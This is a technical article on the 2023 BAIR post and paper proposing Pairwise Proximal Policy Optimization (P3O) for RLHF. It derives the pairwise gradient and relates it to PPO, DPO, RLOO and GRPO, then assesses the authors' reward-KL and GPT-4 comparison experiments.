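# "Rethinking the Role of PPO in RLHF": the 2023 BAIR Blog post and its case for pairwise policy optimization

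## What the post proposed and the training method it criticized

"Rethinking the Role of PPO in RLHF" is a 2023 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) Blog by Tianhao Wu, Banghua Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. It discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers use to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. In RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a numerical score. The post points out a mismatch between these comparisons and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that then trains the language model, because PPO takes answers one at a time and uses the absolute score of each. It proposes an alternative, Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which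 samples two answers to each prompt and trains the language model on the difference between their scores.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues make the technical case in the accompanying paper, *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which the account below follows. They presented it as a talk at the Foundation Models for Decision Making workshop at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

### The three stages of RLHF

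A language model that has only been pre-trained can continue text from the internet, but that is different from answering a question helpfully. The best-known method for training a model to answer helpfully comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.

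The second step was reward modeling. Contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model starts as the fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed, and it learns to output a single number for a prompt and response. Wu and colleagues explain that people compare complete responses because labelers often find it hard to assign a score directly or to compare anything smaller.

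To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give the labelers' choices high probability by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

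Scores of 1 and 0 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, so the comparisons don't determine the general level of the scores for any prompt. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the overall level was arbitrary and added a constant to the reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences in level between prompts, which remain an arbitrary result of training. The Berkeley group based their objection to PPO on these differences.

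The third stage is reinforcement learning. Here researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The aim is a high score without too much drift from the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

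The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. $\beta$ is usually small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which seem harder to exploit.

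Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this recipe, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO was the optimizer in the third stage, and it became the default.

### How PPO works

A language model writes a response by randomly sampling tokens (words or pieces of words) from its own probabilities. Because the tokens are discrete, the response's score can't be differentiated directly with respect to the language model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead have the model write a response, score it with the reward model, and make its tokens more or less likely according to the score.

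*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO five years before InstructGPT and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between collecting new samples with the current policy and taking several gradient steps on them.

"How well it did" needs a standard. Suppose the model usually scores 3 on an easy prompt. A response that scores 2 is then a bad one, even though 2 is a positive number. PPO therefore subtracts an expected reward, which comes from a second learned predictor, the value function or critic. The remainder is the advantage:

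$$A = \text{reward received} - \text{reward expected}$$

A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. In PPO, this baseline comes from the value function, another large network that has to be trained alongside the policy. PPO for language models also needs a frozen reference model and a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value function with the reward model's weights.

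The other main ingredient is a brake. PPO takes several gradient steps on samples from one fixed version of the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so after the first step the samples are slightly out of date. The ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ corrects for that, and clipping limits how far it can go:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 10% and its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability only up to 12%. If the advantage is negative, it rewards lowering the probability only down to 8%. Clipping doesn't limit the correction for a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this setting, 0.74 with the best KL penalty they tried in its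 place, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Clipping may matter less for language models. Lambert notes that many developers take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

PPO must also divide one score among hundreds of tokens. It adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward and subtracts each token's share of the KL penalty from that token's reward. The value function predicts the final outcome again after every token, and Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) uses the changes in that prediction to assign credit to each token.

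Suppose the value function predicts 0.2 before the first token of a three-token response, 0.6 after it and 0.5 after the second, and the finished response scores 1.0. Ignoring the penalty, the changes are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5. GAE computes each token's advantage by adding its own change to the later changes, which count for less the further away they are. With a decay factor of 0.95, which Lambert describes as a common default, the advantages are about 0.76, 0.38 and 0.50. Labelers did not judge half-finished responses, so the value function extrapolates its intermediate predictions from final scores.

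### One action or many

PPO in this form treats writing a response as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The alternative is to treat the whole response as a single action that receives one reward, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.

Wu and colleagues chose the bandit formulation, which treats a whole response as a single action. Labelers compare whole responses, and the reward model returns one number when the response is complete, so the data contain no token-level signal. PPO has to estimate one with a value function and GAE, which both introduce approximation error and extra settings to tune. Wu and colleagues allow for exceptions such as math problems, where a grader can give partial credit for a partly correct answer.

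The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an update on the whole response still reaches every token, but it gives them all the same weight. A good opening and a bad last paragraph are therefore reinforced or discouraged together, and it takes many more samples to separate them. An accurate value function could tell them apart sooner, so the case for the bandit formulation depends partly on the assumption that value functions for text are not very accurate. The two formulations were also less distinct in practice than their names suggest. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a bandit environment, yet they apply the KL penalty to each token and train a value function.

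Wu and colleagues also objected that PPO is unstable. They cite earlier work that traces the instability to choices such as how to normalize, scale and clip rewards, how to normalize advantages and how to initialize the critic. They add that shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount can change what PPO does, even though it doesn't change the preferences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* later reported that its PPO runs, which initialized the value model from the reward model's weights, were "quite robust" to reward models with very different output ranges. That result doesn't fully answer the objection, because differences in range between reward models are coarser than shifts from prompt to prompt.

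### The alternatives in 2023

Dissatisfaction with PPO was common by then, and several groups had already replaced some or all of it.

The most radical proposal was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Stanford. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about the objective above: its best policy has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

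$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

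DPO uses no separate reward model, no value function and no sampling during training. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues also attributed some of PPO's instability to the baseline, because the policy gradient may be very noisy without one and a learned value function, or critic, can be hard to optimize. The Berkeley paper raises much the same concern about the critic.

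DPO trains entirely on comparisons, as the Berkeley group wanted, but it gets no feedback on the policy's current responses. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, often generated by an earlier model, so Wu and colleagues class it as offline training. They put two ranking methods, RRHF and PRO, in the same category; both fine-tune a model according to how the rewards rank its responses. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) does sample new text from the model. It generates several responses to a prompt, fine-tunes on the one with the highest score, and repeats. It uses the reward model only to pick the best response and ignores how much higher that response scored than the others.

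Zhu had already tried a gentler repair. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, kept PPO's token-level advantages and changed what happens to them. Their method, APA, computes a target for the log probability of each token, namely its value under the initial model plus the advantage divided by a constant $\lambda$, and penalizes the squared distance from that target:

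$$\big(\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - A(s,a)/\lambda - \log\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

APA does not use the probability ratio, so it needs no clipping. Its one main setting, $\lambda$, controls how far the model drifts from the initial one. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that APA scored consistently higher than PPO for the same number of samples and was less likely to collapse suddenly during training. It still needed estimates of the advantage, so the Berkeley group's later objection to the critic applies to it too.

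P3O keeps PPO's loop of sampling from the current policy and scoring with a separate reward model. It also keeps the KL penalty, now subtracted once from the score of the whole response, and the probability ratio and clipping, the latter in two versions. It drops the value function, GAE and token-by-token advantages. Instead, it samples a second response to the same prompt, and each response's score serves as the baseline for the other. A single sampled score is a noisy estimate of the expected reward, but it is unbiased and needs no training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a precedent outside language generation, a pairwise policy gradient that Xu and colleagues published in 2020 for learning to rank items such as search results. P3O added the clipping and the KL control.

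## The mathematical argument: reward shifts and pairwise updates

Comparisons leave the general level of the scores for each prompt undetermined, and Wu and colleagues argue that a training algorithm should therefore ignore it. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + d(x)$$

The shift $d(x)$ may be 5 for one prompt and −40 for another, but every response to the same prompt gets the same amount. In the Bradley-Terry loss it cancels:

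$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) + d(x) - r(x,y_l) - d(x)\big) = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The shift also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses. Because the shift can differ between prompts, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. If a reward model gives a poem 3 and a bug fix 2, an equivalent model could give the poem 3 and the bug fix 12.

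Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if it makes identical updates under $r$ and $r'$, given the same batch of prompts and responses. By their Theorem 2, P3O and DPO are invariant, but PPO is not if its value function starts out the same under both rewards.

The proof for P3O takes one line because the rewards enter the update only as a difference. Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model to shift, so the theorem covers an online version. In that version, the policy generates two responses and the reward model labels the first as the winner with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, which also depends only on the difference.

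PPO subtracts a value function instead. For a single-token response, the advantage is $r - V(x)$ under the first reward and $r + d(x) - V(x)$ under the second. These are equal only if the value function has also risen by $d(x)$, which it has not if it starts from the same parameters under both rewards. In a longer response, GAE discounts the shift at each step back from the last token. With a decay factor $\lambda$ of 0.95, a shift of 100 raises the advantage by 100 at the last token, 95 at the token before it, and about 8 at a token 50 places from the end.

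### Deriving the pairwise gradient

P3O's update is the ordinary policy gradient in another form. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)$$

The probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, so $\sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = 0$, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the sum unchanged. Wu and colleagues subtract the policy's mean reward, $\sum_{y_2} \pi(y_2)\,r(y_2)$:

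$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1} r(y_1)\,\nabla\pi(y_1) - \sum_{y_1,y_2} r(y_2)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1)$$

Multiplying the first sum by $\sum_{y_2}\pi(y_2)$, which equals one, allows the two to merge:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1,y_2} \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1)\Big]$$

The two responses are independent draws from the same policy, so the formula is equally valid with their labels swapped. The average of the two versions is the pairwise policy gradient:

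$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\left[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]$$

Each pair makes the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the gap in their scores. Xu and colleagues had already used such a gradient for ranking. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) later proved the identity as a lemma and added that the factor of one half disappears if the expectation counts each pair only with the better solution first.

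After the first gradient step on a batch, both responses come from an out-of-date policy. The correction is therefore a product of two ratios, $\rho_i = \pi(y_i)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\rho_1\rho_2\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]$$

### Two ways to clip

Wu and colleagues offer two ways of limiting the size of this update. Version 1 clips each response separately. For $y_1$ it treats $c = (r(y_1) - r(y_2))\,\rho_2$ as a constant and uses PPO's formula with $c$ in place of the advantage:

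$$\min\big(c\,\rho_1,\ c\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_1,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

It does the same for $y_2$ with the roles reversed, and averages the two. Version 2 clips the pair jointly. It treats $w = (r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,\rho_1\rho_2$ as a constant and limits how far the log-ratio $\delta = \log(\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2))$ can move from its old value:

$$\min\big(w\,\delta,\ w\,\mathrm{clip}(\delta,\ \delta_{\mathrm{old}}-\epsilon,\ \delta_{\mathrm{old}}+\epsilon)\big)$$

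Suppose $y_1$ scored higher and $\epsilon = 0.2$. Version 1 stops pushing $y_1$ up once it is 20% more likely than before, and stops pushing $y_2$ down once it is 20% less likely. At those limits, the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ have grown by a factor of 1.5. Version 2 stops when the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, but it doesn't limit either probability alone, so both responses could become much less likely together without reaching that threshold.

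These limits apply to whole responses, which makes them much tighter than PPO's limits on single tokens. An 80-token response becomes 20% more likely when each token becomes about 0.23% more likely.

*Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler form of joint clipping that multiplies $\delta$ by the plain reward difference and leaves out $\rho_1\rho_2$. The two forms agree on the first gradient step, when both ratios equal one, but can differ after that.

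### A two-response example

A toy case shows how a reward shift affects gradient noise. Suppose a policy can give only two responses, A and B, and a single logit $\theta$ sets the probability of A to $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$, each response has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of its log probability with respect to $\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the expected gradient is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If they score 101 and 100, it is $0.5 \times 101 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 100 \times 0.5$, which is again 0.25.

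An estimate from one sampled response, however, is much noisier with the second set of rewards. With the first set, it is either 0.5 or 0, for a standard deviation of 0.25. With the second, it is either 50.5 or −50, for a standard deviation of 50.25, and reducing that to 0.25 would require averaging over about 40,000 responses. The pairwise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 with either set, because it is always 0.5 when the pair contains both responses and 0 when it contains the same one twice.

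A pair costs two responses, however, so the fair comparison is with other ways of using two.

| Estimate from two responses | Standard deviation, rewards 1 and 0 | Standard deviation, rewards 101 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline, averaged | 0.18 | 35.5 |
| Pairwise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact value function, averaged | 0 | 0 |

The pairwise estimate is far better than no baseline when the rewards are far from zero, and slightly worse when they are near it. An exact value function does better than both. If the value function is off by $e$, the standard deviation in its row becomes about $0.35\,|e|$. When the gap between A and B is 1, it therefore still does better than the pairwise estimate as long as the error is below about 0.71. The case for pairs depends on how large the value function's errors are relative to the reward differences between responses.

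The mean reward is the ideal baseline here only because the gradients for A and B are equally large. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is generally an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient. Neither PPO's value function nor P3O's second response is designed to estimate that average.

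### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 2 is about single updates on a fixed batch, so it doesn't imply that PPO's goal changes under $r'$. The exact policy gradient is unchanged because the extra term is $d(x)\sum_y \nabla\pi(y \mid x) = 0$. The best policy is also unchanged, because the shift multiplies the numerator and the normalizing constant by the same factor in the closed form that DPO starts from. Any harm from the shift has to come from noise and an inaccurate value function.

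An inaccurate value function can cause bias as well as noise. When $\lambda$ is below 1, a token followed by few others receives more of an unexpected reward shift than a token that leads to a long continuation. For example, if $\lambda = 0.95$ and the value function has not yet learned a shift of 1, a token that ends the response gains the full 1, while a token with 20 more after it gains about 0.36. A positive shift therefore biases PPO toward short responses, and a negative one toward long responses, until the value function learns the shift. With $\lambda = 1$, this bias disappears and only the noise remains.

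A value function that learns $d(x)$ removes both effects. If its estimates rise by $d(x)$ at every position in the response, and PPO uses no other discounting, every advantage is the same as under $r$. How much the shift harms PPO therefore depends on how fast the critic learns the typical score for each prompt, which the theorem does not address.

The argument also depends on the value function starting out the same under both reward models. InstructGPT initializes the value function from the reward model, so two different reward models would give two different value functions. If the reward models differ by a constant in the final layer, the value functions differ by the same constant and PPO's updates are identical. A shift that varies by prompt carries over to the value function only to the extent that the network's output partway through a response already includes it. This may help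 explain the robustness that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reported with the same initialization.

Subtracting the batch's average reward takes less computation than learning a value function, but it removes only a shift that all prompts share. Suppose one prompt's responses score 101 and 100 and another's score −99 and −100. Subtracting the batch average of 0.5 barely changes these rewards. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which is about 100, would shrink the meaningful one-point differences within each prompt to about 0.01.

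PPO can be made invariant to these shifts by subtracting a separate average reward for each prompt. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning began. During PPO, they subtracted the mean score of those responses from every reward for that prompt. They aimed to limit the damage from noisy reward models, but the subtraction also cancels $d(x)$ exactly. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4 as the judge and human annotators settling unclear cases. It won more often than it lost against ordinary PPO on four test sets, by margins of 6 to 28 percentage points, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of canceling shifts.

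### Shift and scale

Wu and colleagues attribute PPO's problem to "the need to calibrate the reward scale". The word "scale" is misleading, since their theorem is about adding a constant to the rewards. P3O is not, however, invariant to multiplying them. If every reward doubles, the differences between rewards double too, as does the part of the update that comes from the reward model.

P3O is arguably right to respond to the scale of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling a one-point gap between two responses raises the predicted chance of preferring the better one from 73% to 88%. Comparison data can be used to test which prediction is more accurate, so the scale of the scores carries information about preferences, while their level does not. The scale also affects how far the policy moves from its starting point. Doubling the rewards with the KL coefficient $\beta$ fixed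 gives the same optimal policy as halving $\beta$ with the rewards fixed. A developer who switches reward models may therefore have to retune $\beta$ for P3O, just as for PPO.

### Equivalence with RLOO, and the difference from GRPO

Two methods that later became common in language-model training are close relatives of P3O. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed it for RLHF as a simpler replacement for PPO. With $K = 2$, the advantages are $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$, and the average gradient is

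$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(r_1-r_2)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1) + (r_2-r_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1-r_2)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

This is P3O's gradient when the samples are fresh and nothing is clipped. Ahmadian and colleagues give the same two-sample loss in an appendix and describe it as a contrastive loss weighted by the difference in reward. The KL penalty also matches, since P3O applies it to the reward and Lambert notes that RLOO does too.

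The link also shows how to extend P3O beyond two responses, which Wu and colleagues left for future work. For any $K$, RLOO's formula expands to the average of the pairwise gradient over all pairs in the group. Averaging over all pairs uses the samples more efficiently than splitting them into separate pairs. In the two-response example, four responses split into two pairs give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.18, while comparing all six pairs reduces it to 0.10.

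Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, GRPO would be the same as RLOO up to a constant factor. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that RLOO can equivalently subtract the mean of the whole group if it divides the sum by $K-1$ instead of $K$.

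As Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the reward difference when there are two responses. Each reward's distance from the mean is $|r_1 - r_2|/2$, and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, or zero in a tie. A gap of 0.01, which under Bradley-Terry means a preference of 50.2% to 49.8%, has the same effect as a gap of 5, which means 99.3% to 0.7%. P3O would weight the second pair 500 times as heavily.

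GRPO in this form is unaffected by shifting or rescaling the rewards, but it also discards the strength of the preference, so it gives full weight to tiny differences that may be errors in the reward model. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis suggests a more favorable reading, in which GRPO with groups of two maximizes the probability that a new response beats one from the previous policy. That is a reasonable goal, though different from maximizing the average reward.

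In larger groups, the size of the reward gap between two responses matters again, but so do the other responses' rewards. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the example of two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only responses in the group, their advantages differ by 2. Adding two more responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces the difference to about 0.9.

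Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a fraction $p$ of the model's attempts are correct, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that RLOO weights the prompt by $p(1-p)$ and GRPO by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt with a 10% success rate gets 36% as much weight as one with a 50% success rate under RLOO, and 60% as much under GRPO. GRPO's update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of average accuracy.

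DPO's gradient also points along $\nabla\log(\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l))$, as Wu and colleagues observe, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping. The methods differ in how they weight each pair. DPO's weight depends on how strongly the policy already favors the preferred response, compared with the reference model. P3O's weight is the difference in reward between the two responses minus the difference in their KL penalties. Once the policy is optimal, all responses to a prompt have the same penalized reward, so the weight is zero for every pair and the noise in P3O's gradient disappears. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty in the loss, outside the advantage, so with two responses its advantages stay at +1 and −1 even at its own optimum.

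## The authors' experiments with P3O

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested P3O on two common RLHF tasks: summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset and answering users in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model for summarization and models of 1 billion and 6 billion parameters for dialogue. Every run started from a supervised fine-tuned model, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model based on the open model GPT-J scored the responses.

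The researchers compared P3O with PPO and DPO. For PPO, they followed the implementation in trlX, an open-source RLHF library. They ran DPO online, with the reward model labeling fresh pairs, so all three methods learned from newly generated responses evaluated by the same reward model. They tested both versions of P3O, one that clips each response separately (V1) and one that clips the pair jointly (V2).

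### Why they plotted reward against KL divergence

A policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so a high reward alone doesn't show that its answers are good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the policy's score from the smaller model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

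$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score.

Wu and colleagues judged each algorithm by what they call the KL-reward frontier, a curve of reward against KL divergence from the starting policy. They measured both every 500 gradient steps, averaging over 200 test prompts for summaries and 280 for dialogue. They tracked divergence as well as reward because, if two policies earn the same reward, the one that has moved less from its starting point has probably exploited fewer of the reward model's mistakes.

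A better frontier in the P3O experiments need not mean better answers, however, because the reward on that curve comes from the same model that trained the policies. Gao and colleagues give two further reasons for caution about such plots. First, they advise against using KL to compare how far different algorithms have optimized, because algorithms use it so differently. In their experiments, PPO needed far more KL than generating many responses and keeping the best one, yet PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Second, they found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the smaller model's score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, though they suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

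Limiting KL is still the standard advice for avoiding over-optimization, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which also works out how large the limit should be. In its analysis, the true reward grows roughly with the square root of KL until KL reaches about the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7.

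### Reward and KL results

On TL;DR, P3O-V2 had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence of the three methods. DPO learned faster, but at the same reward its KL was 25% higher than P3O-V2's. P3O-V1 reached a slightly higher reward than P3O-V2 but with a higher KL, so Wu and colleagues left it out of the summarization chart.

On dialogue, the authors compared P3O-V1 with PPO and P3O-V2 with DPO. At both model sizes, P3O's curve was above the other method's throughout, and they put the gain in reward at 0.1 to 0.3. This is a real but modest improvement by the reward model's measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 52% of the time with a gap of 0.1 and about 57% with a gap of 0.3.

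### Head-to-head comparisons

The group also had GPT-4 compare answers to the dialogue prompts. They gave it two responses in random order, and it explained in a sentence which was more helpful before picking one. P3O (always the V2 variant in these comparisons) won 57.0% of its comparisons with PPO and 69.3% of those with the starting model. GPT-4 also preferred P3O to DPO, which won 45.4% of their comparisons. When the reward model picked the winner instead, DPO won 49.5%, so the two methods were almost level by the measure they were trained on.

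An appendix gives the averages for the checkpoints used in these comparisons:

| | P3O | DPO | PPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL per response | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| KL per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Length in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

The average reward gap of 0.311 between P3O and PPO corresponds to a Bradley-Terry preference of about 58%, close to GPT-4's 57.0%. The gap between P3O and the starting model corresponds to 71%, against GPT-4's 69.3%. Converting average rewards this way is approximate, but it suggests that GPT-4's preferences mostly confirmed what the reward model had already measured.

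DPO is the exception, because it matched P3O's reward and still lost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DPO's higher KL, and conclude that reward win rates must be adjusted for KL to match GPT-4's. The evidence for that is thin, because they don't report error bars on the win rates. If GPT-4 judged 280 prompts, the number used for the dialogue curves, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. DPO's 45.4% could then be due to chance, while P3O's 57.0% against PPO probably would not be.

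Response length also accounts for part of DPO's extra KL. DPO's KL was 22% higher than P3O's per response but only about 11% higher per token, because its responses were 10% longer. Length matters even more in the comparison with PPO, where P3O's KL per token was almost twice PPO's. At that rate, responses of PPO's average length would have given P3O a KL of about 13.

### Ablations

Two further experiments on the dialogue task changed one part of P3O at a time. In the first, the group ran P3O-V2 with and without clipping at learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $1\times10^{-5}$. Clipping improved the trade-off between reward and KL, especially early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. It helped more at higher learning rates, as one would expect, because small steps already keep the probability ratios close to 1.

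The other experiment varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ over 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values improved the curve slightly but lowered the final reward, so Wu and colleagues suggest using a small one. Gao and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they added a KL penalty to PPO, but it didn't carry over to the gold score.

### How fair the comparison with PPO was

The design favored PPO in several ways. The group tried five learning rates for PPO, from $0.5\times10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$, chose the one with the best frontier, and reused it for P3O and DPO without further tuning. P3O generates two responses per prompt, so they doubled PPO's batch size to give every method the same number of responses, which meant PPO saw twice as many prompts. The larger batch should also have helped PPO, since Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report in *trlX* that it needs large batches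 for reliable gradient estimates. The implementation had also been used for this task before, as trlX's *Examples* include a PPO run on the same dialogue dataset with the same reward model.

The choice of checkpoints is harder to defend. For the GPT-4 comparisons, the group took the checkpoint with the highest reward from each method, which gave P3O a KL of 9.83 and PPO a KL of 7.02. P3O beat PPO, but some of its lead may come from having moved further from the starting model. PPO had gained 0.58 in reward over that model, and P3O 0.89. If PPO's gain had kept growing with the square root of KL, it would have been 0.69 at P3O's KL, and if it had grown in direct proportion, 0.82. By this rough estimate, the difference in KL explains between a third and three-quarters of the gap in reward. Comparing checkpoints with equal KL would have settled how much of P3O's lead comes from its higher KL.

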